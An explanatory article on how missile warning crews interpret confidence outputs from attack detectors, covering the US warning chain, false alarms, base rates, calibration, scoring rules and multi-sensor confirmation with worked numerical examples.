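# Confidence outputs from AI attack detectors and how missile warning crews use them

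## How missile warning works and what a confidence statement means

A missile warning system is a network of infrared satellites, radars and command posts that detects missile launches and warns a government of any that threaten it. The warning crew on watch assesses each detection and reports it up the chain of command. Crews already use a lot of automation, and the US military is now looking at automating more of the sorting of detections with machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past examples. An attack detector is software that uses sensor data to estimate whether a missile attack is in progress. Its confidence output is any indication of how likely its result is to be right, whether as a number, a category or a colour. The crew may have only minutes to decide how much to rely on that output.

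A North Korean missile test in 2022 shows how unreliable readings from those first minutes can be. North Korea launched a ballistic missile eastward at about 7:30 a.m. on 11 January, the afternoon of 10 January on the US West Coast. *Early warning systems first suggested North Korean missile could hit US* (Lillis, Starr and Liebermann) reports that initial readings suggested the missile could threaten areas as far away as the Aleutian Islands or the California coast. US Northern Command and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, dismissed those readings within minutes, and the missile came down in the sea between China and Japan. Meanwhile, the Federal Aviation Administration had stopped some West Coast departures for about 15 minutes, and controllers could not tell pilots why.

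Accounts conflict over who prompted the ground stop. NORAD insists that it issued no warning and that the aviation agency made the decision itself. Yet Air Force Times' *Did the military prepare to shoot down a North Korean missile* (2022) cites air traffic messages in which NORAD advised of a launch affecting airspace from the Aleutians south to Los Angeles. Ground stop orders were out by 2:32 pm, minutes after the launch, and a second advisory followed sixteen minutes later. Both accounts can be true if an advisory does not count as a warning. On the bad readings, the weapons expert Jeffrey Lewis told CNN that nobody can calculate a trajectory well until the engine stops firing. A sensor viewing a missile from an awkward angle may show that it is climbing but not which way it is going.

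### From launch to president

Part of the American procedure is public in SI 534-16, a missile warning instruction that US Strategic Command, which directs the country's nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. Its director, Hayes (2026), analyses the text in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and warns that a later version may have replaced it. Parts of the instruction are clearly out of date. It treats the Defense Support Program, a family of infrared satellites that first flew in 1970, as a working source of data, but the Space Force retired the last two of those satellites in September 2026, according to Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. The instruction's division of labour, which is probably less dated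 than its equipment list, gives warning three roles: detection, discrimination and notification.

When a missile lifts off, an infrared satellite picks up the heat of its exhaust and sends the data to ground stations, chiefly at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. The unit there, Mission Delta 4, runs three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar, according to Space Operations Command, its parent command in the Space Force. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from the background, which includes aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. If noise looks enough like a launch, the sensor or its operator may report one.

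Discrimination is the next job. Analysts and software use the direction of flight, the place of launch and other characteristics to separate events that threaten US interests from events that do not. In January 2022 detection worked, since there really was a missile, and discrimination failed for a few minutes. (Radar engineers use the same word more narrowly. When Combat Forces Command announced that it had accepted the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska for missile warning, it meant a radar that can tell lethal objects from harmless ones flying near them.)

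Ground radars should pick up the missile some minutes after the satellite does. *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) describes radar confirming the attack and predicting where the warheads will land. Officers took no significant action on satellite data alone, except where a single source gave early and substantial evidence. Confirmation by two sensor types that work on different physical principles is called dual phenomenology. According to the same article, the operator of a Pave Paws radar passed on "his or her confidence in the validity of the report" along with the track data. Confidence statements made by people have therefore been part of missile warning for at least four decades.

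Notification means telling the command centres who launched what, when and from where. In the 1985 account, NORAD's command director called the sensor sites while the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon opened a "missile display conference", a conference call with the other command posts. The 2011 instruction refers to National Event and National Threat conferences. NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America, and Strategic Command makes an assessment if the responsible command cannot. Most alerts end well below the highest level of conference. Hayes reproduces a count from a 1985 thesis. In that count, routine conferences more than doubled from the late 1970s and conferences to evaluate a possible threat rose fourfold, but only six events led to a threat assessment conference.

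The warning chain ends with the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites an estimate that more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support that authority. False warnings can arise in many of these systems. In 1979 someone loaded a test disk into NORAD's live computers and produced a false attack warning, which officers took three minutes to recognise as false. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip put false attack signals on screens at two other command centres. An attack detector's measured error rate would not have accounted for either incident, because neither was caused by a sensor error.

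### What is public about machine learning in the chain

Officials have said most about False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, a Space Force project. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, explains the problem it is meant to solve: Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A real event here is something like an actual missile launch, and hardly ever an attack. The figures imply about five real events a month. But Hayes says six to 20 missiles is typical for a single quiet shift at Buckley, so the two sources must be counting different things.

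The software compares dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and classifies the track as real or false. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut false tracks by 80% and discarded no real event. Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real. If the mix was the same as in daily operations, about 83 were, and missing none of 83 is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3.5% at 95% confidence. The result is encouraging for a filter, but it is rather weak evidence for a system whose worst error is missing a missile.

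Crews can overrule the software only if they see the tracks it rejects. Sodders describes the aim as showing operators fewer false events. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which develops the software, told C4ISRNET in 2024 that it would mark a doubtful track but still show it to the operator, who would decide. Stengel also said that developers must add new foreign weapons to the training material as they appear, and that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

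The Space Force expected to accept this software for operations by early 2025. In November, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still qualified the software's benefits with "if successful". Space Operations Command did accept other new processing software for satellite warning data in September 2025, but its announcement mentioned speed, accuracy and cyber defence, not machine learning.

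More recently, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, requested bids for software that fuses satellite imagery, radar, video and intelligence reports and generates "confidence-scored alerts" (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The alerts may go to an analyst who decides, to a person who supervises, or straight into automated workflows. Bids were due by 24 September 2026, and the article describes a request, not a fielded system. The requirements Peck lists cover delay (at most five seconds from data to display), data volume, speed and accuracy. They don't cover calibration, the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Without calibration, a crew cannot take a confidence score at face value.

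Senior officers have consistently said that humans will make the key decisions. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, praised the "decision advantage" AI provides but also stressed the need for a human decision in the loop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). His successor, Richard Correll, has said that AI will not replace humans for key decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Congress wrote a similar principle into the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which calls for "positive human actions" in executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording covers the execution of the order but does not specify how much software may shape the assessment on which a president acts.

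Analysts go further than officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* says that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, but names no system. Hayes supposes that AI applications "no doubt" supplement the modernised network. Agahi calls the existing systems semi-automated and says that human operators still interpret the incoming data. These descriptions may be compatible, since "simpler forms of AI" could cover almost any automatic classification. They do not establish that the US warning chain uses a machine-learned attack detector today.

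### Hits, misses and the threshold

To use a confidence output, a crew needs to know which claim it refers to. "This is a real missile and not solar glare", "this missile is heading for North America" and "an attack on the United States is under way" are separate claims. In the North Korean case, the first was true and the other two were false. The Space Force's false-track software addresses only whether a track is real. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches and still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat. Crews could also mistake colour codes for confidence levels. In SI 534-16, green, yellow and red show how much of a threat area a type of sensor covers (75% or more is green, less than 25% is red), not how likely an attack is.

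Signal detection theory is a standard way of scoring any yes-or-no detector. When the question is whether an attack is in progress, an alarm during an attack is a hit, silence during an attack is a miss, and an alarm when there is no attack is a false alarm. Strategic Command has close equivalents of the false alarm and the miss for units that warn of shorter-range missiles in a region, or "theatre". A "false report" is a released report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release. A "mission failure" is an event that met the criteria but for which no operator released a report.

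A detector usually reaches its yes or no by condensing the sensor data into a single score and sounding the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. SI 534-16 acknowledges this tradeoff, saying that the military can adjust the "anomalous report rate" for each of the three roles, but that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

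Official doctrine sets different thresholds for different users of the same satellites. Short-range missiles arrive so quickly that theatre commanders have chosen what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which means getting the fastest possible report and accepting more false ones. Strategic warning, which goes to the president, must be "unambiguous". Hayes objects that real information is normally degraded, and that designing systems and procedures around unambiguous information is likely to be "misleading if not delusional". His objection is reasonable, since the instruction itself acknowledges that anomalous reports will always occur.

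Sensitivity is how well the detector separates attacks from everything else, regardless of the threshold. The usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"). If attack scores and non-attack scores form bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the detector does no better than chance.

Suppose an attack detector assesses 200 ambiguous events a year, meaning events that survive the first screening and might be an attack. It raises the alarm for 99% of attacks and 1% of non-attacks, which corresponds to a d′ of about 4.65. In a year without an attack, it would raise two false alarms on average. The figure of 200 is an assumption because, as Hayes notes, no current public data show how many events crews detect and dismiss each day.

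Designers can change the threshold without changing the detector's sensitivity. If they lower it until the detector catches 99.9% of attacks, it also flags 5.9% of non-attacks, or about twelve false alarms a year. If they raise it until there is one false alarm in five years, the detector misses 5.9% of attacks. No threshold eliminates both errors, and only a better sensor or algorithm, meaning a higher d′, can reduce one without increasing the other.

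### From an alarm to a probability of attack

The likelihood ratio measures how much one alarm should change a crew's belief that an attack is under way. It is the probability of an alarm if there is an attack divided by its probability if there is none. The hypothetical detector has a 0.99 probability of sounding an alarm during an attack and a 0.01 probability otherwise, so the ratio is 99.

Bayes' rule combines that ratio with the base rate, the probability that an event is an attack before anyone counts the sensor evidence. In terms of odds the rule is one multiplication:

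odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

In the Space Force's trial, the odds that a track was real were 1 to 1,200 before filtering. The filter passed every real track and a fifth of the false ones, so passing it has a likelihood ratio of 5. That raises the odds to 1 to 240, which means a track that passes is still almost certainly false.

For the attack detector, suppose the base rate is one attack per million events. An alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 99, to roughly 99 in a million, so the posterior probability, the probability of attack given the alarm, is about 1 in 10,000. Counting events gives the same answer. At 200 events a year, a million events take 5,000 years. In that time the detector almost certainly catches the one attack and raises about 10,000 false alarms. A crew can't tell from the alarm alone whether it is the real one.

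So the same detector sounds in 99% of attacks, yet only 0.01% of its alarms are attacks. A crew shown only "99%" could easily mistake it for the chance that an alarm means an attack, which would overstate that chance by a factor of nearly 10,000. When the detector stays silent, the chance of attack falls to about one in a hundred million. All these results depend on the base rate of attacks, which nobody can measure directly and which a crisis would presumably raise.

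A plain alarm also discards information, because it treats every score above the threshold alike. In the bell-curve model, with the threshold halfway between the peaks, a score that barely crosses it has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Such a score is as typical of a false alarm as of an attack, so the chance of attack stays at one in a million. A score at the peak of the attack curve has a likelihood ratio of about 50,000, which raises the chance to nearly 5%. The ratio of 99 applies when the crew knows only that the alarm went off. The 50,000 figure calls for caution, since it comes from the far tail of a curve that no one has observed for real attacks. Still, the wide range of likelihood ratios explains why a designer would want to show the crew a number instead of a plain alarm.

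### A good detector can give bad probabilities

Whether that number can be trusted depends on the detector's calibration. If a detector is calibrated, 70% of the events it rates at 70% turn out to be real. A detector can be calibrated without being sensitive, and vice versa. The invented test below contains 10,000 simulated events, of which 100 are attacks. Each detector gives every event one of two probabilities.

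| Detector | Stated probability of attack | Events given this figure | Attacks among them | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, badly calibrated | 99% | 198 | 99 | 50% |
| Sensitive, badly calibrated | 1% | 9,802 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Insensitive, well calibrated | 1.6% | 5,000 | 80 | 1.6% |
| Insensitive, well calibrated | 0.4% | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% |

The sensitive detector is the hypothetical one from above, with labels added. It sorts events very well, putting 99 of the 100 attacks into a group of only 198 events, but a crew that believed its "99%" label would be wrong half the time. The insensitive detector's confidence figures are accurate, but it is nearly useless because it gives its higher figure to half of all events and still leaves out 20 attacks. Its d′ is about 0.85.

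An engineer with this table can calibrate the sensitive detector on the test by relabeling "99%" as "50%" and "1%" as "0.01%". Adjusting a trained detector's outputs this way is called recalibration, and it doesn't change how well the detector sorts. It can't fix the insensitive detector, because changing the labels doesn't move the 20 attacks that detector missed into the right group.

But the relabelling is accurate only for events like those in the test, where one in a hundred was an attack. If a crew uses the relabelled detector where one event in a million is an attack, its "50%" should read 0.01%, even though the software, sensors and sensitivity are unchanged.

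## The case for giving crews a calibrated probability

Supporters of probabilistic warning accept that a detector's percentage depends on the base rate. They propose estimating the base rate openly, updating it with each piece of evidence, and giving the crew the resulting probability of attack. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972) describes an early version of this approach in CIA research, where analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new report and a computer updated the odds. If an analyst thought a troop deployment was twice as likely before a war as in peacetime, the computer doubled the odds of war. Zlotnick considered strategic warning a promising use because it mostly involves weighing two possibilities, that an attack is imminent or that it is not.

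The usual alternative is to describe the likelihood in words, which can hide large differences in risk. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that sorting warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" gives policymakers a false sense of security. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, for example, requires "unambiguous" warning for the president. The Stanford risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, in *Uncertainties, intelligence, and risk management*, advises against presenting the most likely hypothesis as certain. A crew told only that an event is "probably harmless" can't tell whether the chance of an attack is 5% or one in a million.

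### One probability, several thresholds

Whoever sets a binary alarm's threshold decides for everyone who hears it how probable an attack must be to warrant a response. But a crew has several possible responses, and some do much less harm than others if there is no attack. Suppose a response does harm C if there is no attack, and failing to respond does harm L if there is one. Responding is the better choice on average when the probability of attack exceeds C / (C + L).

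Suppose, as an invented example, that a needless conference call does 1 unit of harm and failing to hold one before an attack does 999. The crew should then call the conference at any probability above 0.1%. If dispersing bombers needlessly does 10 units of harm and failing to disperse them before an attack does 990, the threshold is 1%. An alarm set at 1% for the bombers would sound too late for the conference, whereas a probability can inform both decisions. It would also let theatre commanders, who accept more false reports in return for speed, act on a lower figure than the president's advisers would.

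This argument has a mathematical basis. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that anyone who wants the highest expected payoff can safely act on calibrated predictions as if they were correct. Only a perfectly calibrated predictor gives that assurance for every possible decision. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) states the same guarantee for any loss function, meaning any way of penalizing errors. Perfect calibration is hard to achieve, but *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that a weaker and more practical property, decision calibration, is enough when the designer knows which decisions the predictions will serve. It may be enough for a warning centre, which has a fairly short list of such decisions.

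The guarantee doesn't make an insensitive detector useful, and it assumes a user who cares about the average result. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that a user who wants to secure some minimum result with high probability can do equally well with a set of possibilities that very probably contains the truth. That user chooses the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. A president might well reason that way. Still, software can build such a set from the probabilities but can't recover the probabilities from the set.

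### Adding evidence from several sensors

Probabilities also make it possible to combine sensors of unequal quality. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio (infrared) + log likelihood ratio (radar)

The hypothetical example below uses the infrared detector from earlier, which sounds in 99% of attacks and 1% of non-attacks. It adds a radar detector that sounds in 99% of attacks and 0.1% of non-attacks. Logarithms are base 10, and figures are rounded.

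| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Added to log odds | Log odds | Odds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | | −6 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Infrared alarm | 99 | +2 | −4 | 1 to 10,000 |
| Radar alarm | 990 | +3 | −1 | 1 to 10 |

The two alarms together raise the chance of attack from one in a million to about 9%. If the radar should have detected the missile and didn't, that silence is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.01. It subtracts 2 from the base-10 log odds, which takes the odds back to where they started.

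The calculation is right only if the sensors' errors are independent, so that a false infrared alarm doesn't make a false radar alarm more likely. Suppose that in one non-attack in 10,000, a fault in the computers downstream makes both detectors report an attack. (The test disk that someone loaded at NORAD in 1979 was roughly this kind of fault.) The rate at which both detectors give a false alarm then rises from 1 in 100,000 non-attacks to about 11 in 100,000. The combined likelihood ratio falls from 98,000 to about 8,900, and the chance of attack after two alarms falls from 9% to 0.9%.

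Testing each detector separately would hardly reveal the problem, because the fault raises the infrared false alarm rate only from 1% to 1.01% and the radar rate from 0.1% to 0.11%. At the 200 ambiguous events a year assumed earlier, the fault would occur about once in 50 years. Adding sensors doesn't help much either, because if the fault affects all of them, the combined ratio can't exceed 10,000 however many agree. Treating linked sources as a single source with its own likelihood ratio solves the problem if somebody has thought of the link and can estimate how often it matters.

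NORAD used to combine evidence much more crudely. *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear command expert Bruce Blair, who said NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared sensors, ground radar and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two justified a "high-confidence" assessment. Blair worried that international tension plus one false sensor alarm would be enough. Suppose tension has raised the odds of attack a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000. An infrared alarm with a likelihood ratio of 99 then raises the probability to only about 1%, which few people would call high confidence.

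### Updating beliefs about the world first

Tension matters because it changes people's beliefs about the adversary, and those beliefs may differ from person to person. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995), in *Probabilistic interpretation of command and control signals*, split the calculation into two stages. After a warning signal, they first update the probabilities of rival hypotheses about the world, then update the probability of attack under each hypothesis. The overall probability of attack is the average of these attack probabilities, weighted by the updated probability of each hypothesis.

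Suppose the adversary is either at peace or carrying out a war plan. The alarm comes from the infrared detector alone, and all the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Peace | War plan |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the hypothesis before the alarm | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Chance that an event is an attack, if the hypothesis is true | 0.0001% | 10% |
| Chance that an event sets off the alarm | 1.0% | 10.8% |
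| Probability of the hypothesis after the alarm | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Chance of attack after the alarm, if the hypothesis is true | 0.01% | 92% |

An alarm is nearly eleven times as likely under the war plan as without it, so an alarm raises the probability of the war plan from 0.1% to 1.1%. Given the alarm, the chance of attack is 92% under the war plan and 0.01% without it. Weighting those figures by 1.1% and 98.9% gives an overall chance of attack of about 1%.

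A crew could have reached the same 1% in one step by averaging the two base rates and multiplying the odds by 99, but working in two stages lets the crew see where the 1% comes from. Almost all of it depends on the war plan, so intelligence that ruled the plan out would cut the chance of attack to 0.01%. Two officers who disagree can also find out whether they disagree about the sensor or about the adversary.

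### Whether to warn or wait

An analyst needs more than a probability to decide when to raise an alert, because waiting brings more evidence but uses up time that a response needs. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model this decision for an analyst who reports to a single decision maker. In each period, the analyst updates the probability of each possible attack, projects it forward, and calculates the total expected loss for every type of alert at every date from now on. That total is the loss caused by the alert itself plus the expected loss if the attack arrives before the response is ready. The analyst raises the alert now if doing so gives the lowest total, and otherwise waits for the next signal and calculates again.

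Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the model to the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. US stations last picked up signals attributed to the Japanese carriers on 26 November, and naval intelligence took the silence to mean that the carriers were still in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the probability of a silent half-day at 0.8 if the carriers were at home or far out at sea, 0.5 if they were near a likely target, and 0.2 if they were near the Japanese-held Mandate Islands, where American analysts expected plenty of radio traffic. Each further silent half-day made an urgent run towards Hawaii a little more plausible.

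Manila remained the most likely target in the model's estimates, and by 6 December the estimated probability of an attack within seven days on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, was only 2.5%. But the model produced an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the estimate was still close to zero, because it set the loss from an alert there at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a strike without warning.

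The alert is impressive, but it depends heavily on that ratio. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of what the Joint Chiefs would have paid to avoid either outcome, and they say only their own "sense of history" justifies the costs they assigned. They also report that the result was more sensitive to the cost of an unwarned strike than to the cost of an alert or the time needed to respond. A single crisis that ended in an attack also can't show how often the method would raise false alerts.

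The model is also harder to apply to missile warning because it assumes that an attack will eventually come: "No alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature." That was tolerable for December 1941, when Washington already thought war with Japan inevitable, but in missile warning nearly every alarm is false and no attack follows. With the same cost ratio, a crew would act on any chance of attack above roughly 1 in 100,000, which includes the hypothetical detector's ordinary peacetime alarm, at 1 in 10,000. A usable version would need to account realistically for the harm of repeated false alerts.

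The workload is less of an obstacle than it looks. The Pearl Harbor run needed about 14,000 probability assessments, but simple rules generated most of them, and many wouldn't change from one period to the next.

### Training a detector to give honest probabilities

All this requires a detector whose stated probabilities match its evidence. Designers can encourage that through the way they score it. A scoring rule sets a penalty for each forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is strictly proper if the expected penalty is lowest only when the forecaster states the true probability. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". The Brier score is the squared error:

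penalty = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if there was an attack and 0 if there wasn't. If the true probability is q, the average penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, includes a short proof of this.

If an event has a true probability of 10%, stating 10% gives an average penalty of 0.09 under squared error, while stating zero gives 0.10 and stating 50% gives 0.25. Under absolute error, the average penalty is 0.18 for stating 10% but only 0.10 for stating zero, so training would push the detector to report "no attack" with complete confidence.

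The Brier score can barely penalize a large error in the probability of a very rare event. If the true chance of attack is 1 in 10,000 and the detector reports 1 in a million, the report is too low by a factor of 100, but the average Brier penalty rises by only about 0.01%. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, sets the penalty as the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The same error raises its average penalty by about 35%. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which compares five proper rules, also describes the logarithmic score as more sensitive to low-probability forecasts.

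The choice of scoring rule would matter even with unlimited data. A perfect forecaster comes first under every proper rule, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Every attack detector will be imperfect, so its designers have to decide which errors matter most before they can say which version is best.

### The objection that the inputs are guesses

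Critics can reply that this arithmetic starts from made-up numbers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) makes a version of this objection to forecasts of nuclear use, arguing that accurate calibration would require many instances of nuclear use and near misses, and that there have been very few. The base rate of missile attack is hard to estimate for the same reason.

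Zlotnick had heard this complaint inside the CIA, where critics said that analysts would never agree on exact figures. The Bayesians answered that analysts disagree just as much under the traditional method, only less visibly. This is a good argument for writing the figures down, though writing them down doesn't make them more accurate.

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a summary of Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck's work, says that the evidence may be thin and the figures "fuzzy". It defines a probability as a degree of belief, so one can be assigned even without past attacks. It also proposes using further probabilities to express uncertainty about a probability, which the two-stage method does by giving each disputed view of the world a weight.

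Suppose that, in the earlier example, three analysts put the chance of a war plan at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. After the same alarm, their estimates of the chance of attack are about 0.1%, 1% and 9%. All three are above the threshold for calling a conference, though the lowest only just, and all three are too low for any step that requires 20%, so the disagreement doesn't affect those decisions. It matters for the bombers, because their threshold of 1% is in the middle of the range.

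Giving the three analysts equal weight before the alarm yields a chance of attack of about 3.5%, which is high enough to disperse the bombers. The most worried analyst's estimate supplies nine-tenths of that figure. Simeone describes another method, the credal set, which keeps the whole range of plausible probabilities and picks the action whose worst expected result across that range is least bad. With the harms assumed here, it also favours dispersing the bombers. Under both methods, the highest estimate dominates the decision when missing an attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

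Neither method can detect when all three analysts are wrong. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge this limit in their own model, where a mistaken prior affects every later step. A degree of belief can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still be badly calibrated. Designers could have the detector report only its likelihood ratio and leave the base rate to people, but someone would still have to guess the base rate before the crew had a probability of attack.

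## The case for fixed confidence categories and agreement between sensors

A warning crew can state its confidence without guessing a base rate if confidence describes only which sensors have reported a missile and whether their reports agree. NORAD worked this way in the 1980s, according to *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant at the Naval Postgraduate School. The commander of NORAD reported either low or high confidence to the president, based on fixed conditions.

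### What low and high confidence mean

When a launch appears on NORAD's screens, the crew calls the sensor site that reported it. If the site sees nothing, the crew looks for a fault in NORAD's own equipment. If the site's launch and impact points closely match NORAD's, the warning gets at least low confidence.

High confidence requires dual phenomenology, which means that two types of sensor, normally an infrared satellite and then radar, must detect the same missile and roughly agree on where it came from and where it will land. The predicted impact point must also be in friendly territory. NORAD reportedly loosened these peacetime conditions in a crisis.

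Marsh uses the two categories to define two launch policies. "Launch on warning" means firing some of the threatened land-based missiles on a low-confidence warning, while "launch under attack" means waiting for high confidence. Other writers use these terms differently. Marsh describes launch under attack as US policy in 1985.

The exact rule is a little uncertain. Barrett and colleagues, citing Marsh, say that more than one radar system must confirm the launch before NORAD reports high confidence. Marsh's own wording is "more than one family of sensors", which is less strict because one satellite and one radar would satisfy it.

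The principle has long outlasted the equipment of 1985. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction still defines warning coverage by the ability to detect long-range missiles with both infrared and radar. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) describes the satellites and radars as "separate and distinct systems" and says the satellites' warnings "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning".

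### Why the president gets a stricter standard

Theatre commanders, who put speed first, accept warnings that wouldn't meet this standard. According to the passages Hayes quotes from the instruction, their "assured" warnings give an estimated time to impact and the areas at risk, and updates follow. Troops mostly use these warnings for passive defence, such as taking shelter. If a report was false, the unit that sent it cancels it immediately.

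A false strategic warning could cause irreversible harm because, as Marsh points out, commanders can recall bombers but not land-based missiles. That is a good reason to demand "unambiguous" warning before a launch, even if, as Hayes objects, real information is seldom unambiguous. Dual phenomenology gives that word a practical meaning, because a crew can check whether a radar has confirmed a satellite's report. Two officers can settle that question in seconds, but they might never agree on whether the chance of an enemy war plan is 0.1% or 1%.

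Requiring the sensors to agree on launch and impact points also makes their alarms much stronger evidence of an attack. In the earlier two-sensor example, an infrared alarm and a radar alarm raised the chance of attack from one in a million to about 9%. If unrelated false alarms match on both points only once in a hundred times, and real attacks nearly always match, a match multiplies the odds of attack by about 100, which raises the chance to about 91%.

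But the crew can't tell from the category whether the chance of attack is 91%. With a base rate of one in a hundred million, the same evidence would still be rated high confidence, although the chance would be only about 9%. The category also doesn't show the size of the attack. Marsh notes that a mass launch is much easier to recognise as a real attack than a single missile, yet a single missile can also be rated high confidence.

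### How long confirmation takes

Waiting for a second sensor uses up time. In Marsh's timeline, a satellite flags a possible launch within 30 seconds and supplies a launch point and direction within two minutes. Evaluating the report takes another half-minute. The radar then takes three to seven minutes to detect the missile, depending on its trajectory.

The table applies this timeline to an intercontinental missile with a 30-minute flight and to a submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight. Marsh allows three minutes to send and carry out a launch order but considers six minutes more realistic because of the "shock, confusion, dismay, denial" that a real order would cause.

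| Minutes | Intercontinental missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 12 |
| Radar confirmation, after launch | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| Time left to decide, if a launch order takes 3 minutes | 21.5 to 17.5 | 3.5 to none |
| Time left to decide, if a launch order takes 6 minutes | 18.5 to 14.5 | 0.5 to none |

The commander's assessment and the conference calls take about another minute, which leaves the president about 20 minutes at best against land-based missiles and 2.5 minutes against submarine-launched ones. If a submarine fires from 500 miles offshore instead of 1,000, Marsh finds that the president would have no time to decide.

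A president willing to act on low confidence wouldn't have to wait for the radar to confirm an attack. Against land-based missiles, requiring confirmation would shorten the time to decide by only about three minutes, even when the radar was slow. Against submarine-launched missiles, it could use up all the time available. Barrett and colleagues use later estimates that follow the same pattern. For land-based missiles, the best guess is about 15 minutes to decide with confirmation and 20 without it. For submarine-launched missiles, it is practically zero with confirmation and about three minutes without it.

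The rule is hardest to follow against submarine-launched missiles because they can arrive nearly as fast as theatre missiles, but warning of them has to meet the strategic standard.

### Marsh's estimate of a double false alarm

To find out how much safety this waiting adds, Marsh estimated how often two false alarms would coincide by chance. Marsh assumed that false alarms occur independently, at an average of one a year across all sensors. A false alarm of an intercontinental attack can last up to 30 minutes, because real missiles should have landed by then. To cause a mistaken launch, a second false alarm must overlap the first for at least the three minutes that a launch order takes, so it must begin within 27 minutes of the start of the first.

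If λ is the rate of false alarms per minute and k is the window in minutes, then:

probability of a second false alarm within the window = 1 − e^(−λk) ≈ λk

A year has 525,600 minutes, so the probability for a 27-minute window is 27/525,600, or about 0.000051. At one false alarm a year, the average wait for a double false alarm is about 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, the window is nine minutes and the average wait is 58,400 years. By contrast, under a policy of launch on warning, a single false alarm could trigger a launch if it lasted long enough to convince a president, and false alarms occur once a year on average.

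Marsh considers these waits too short, if anything, because the model counts two false alarms from the same family of sensors as a double alarm, although the rule wouldn't, and doesn't require their launch and impact points to match. The wait is longer for submarine-launched missiles only because their shorter flight leaves less time for a second false alarm. It also leaves a president less time to recognise a mistake.

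The wait shrinks with the square of the false alarm rate, so at three false alarms a year it would be about 2,200 years. Marsh based the rate of one a year on six threat assessment conferences in six years. But according to Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), NORAD spokesmen told the Senate that computers and communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. NORAD had kept no records of these faults before June 1980, and not all of them would have looked like an attack.

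### When false alarms share a cause

The assumption that false alarms are independent matters even more. Suppose one false alarm in a thousand has a cause that produces matching reports from both families of sensors. Double false alarms would then occur about once every 950 years instead of once every 19,467, and nearly all would come from the shared cause. Marsh partly concedes this, writing that the system's complexity protects only against "isolated failures" and that multiple errors become more dangerous as activity around a possible threat increases.

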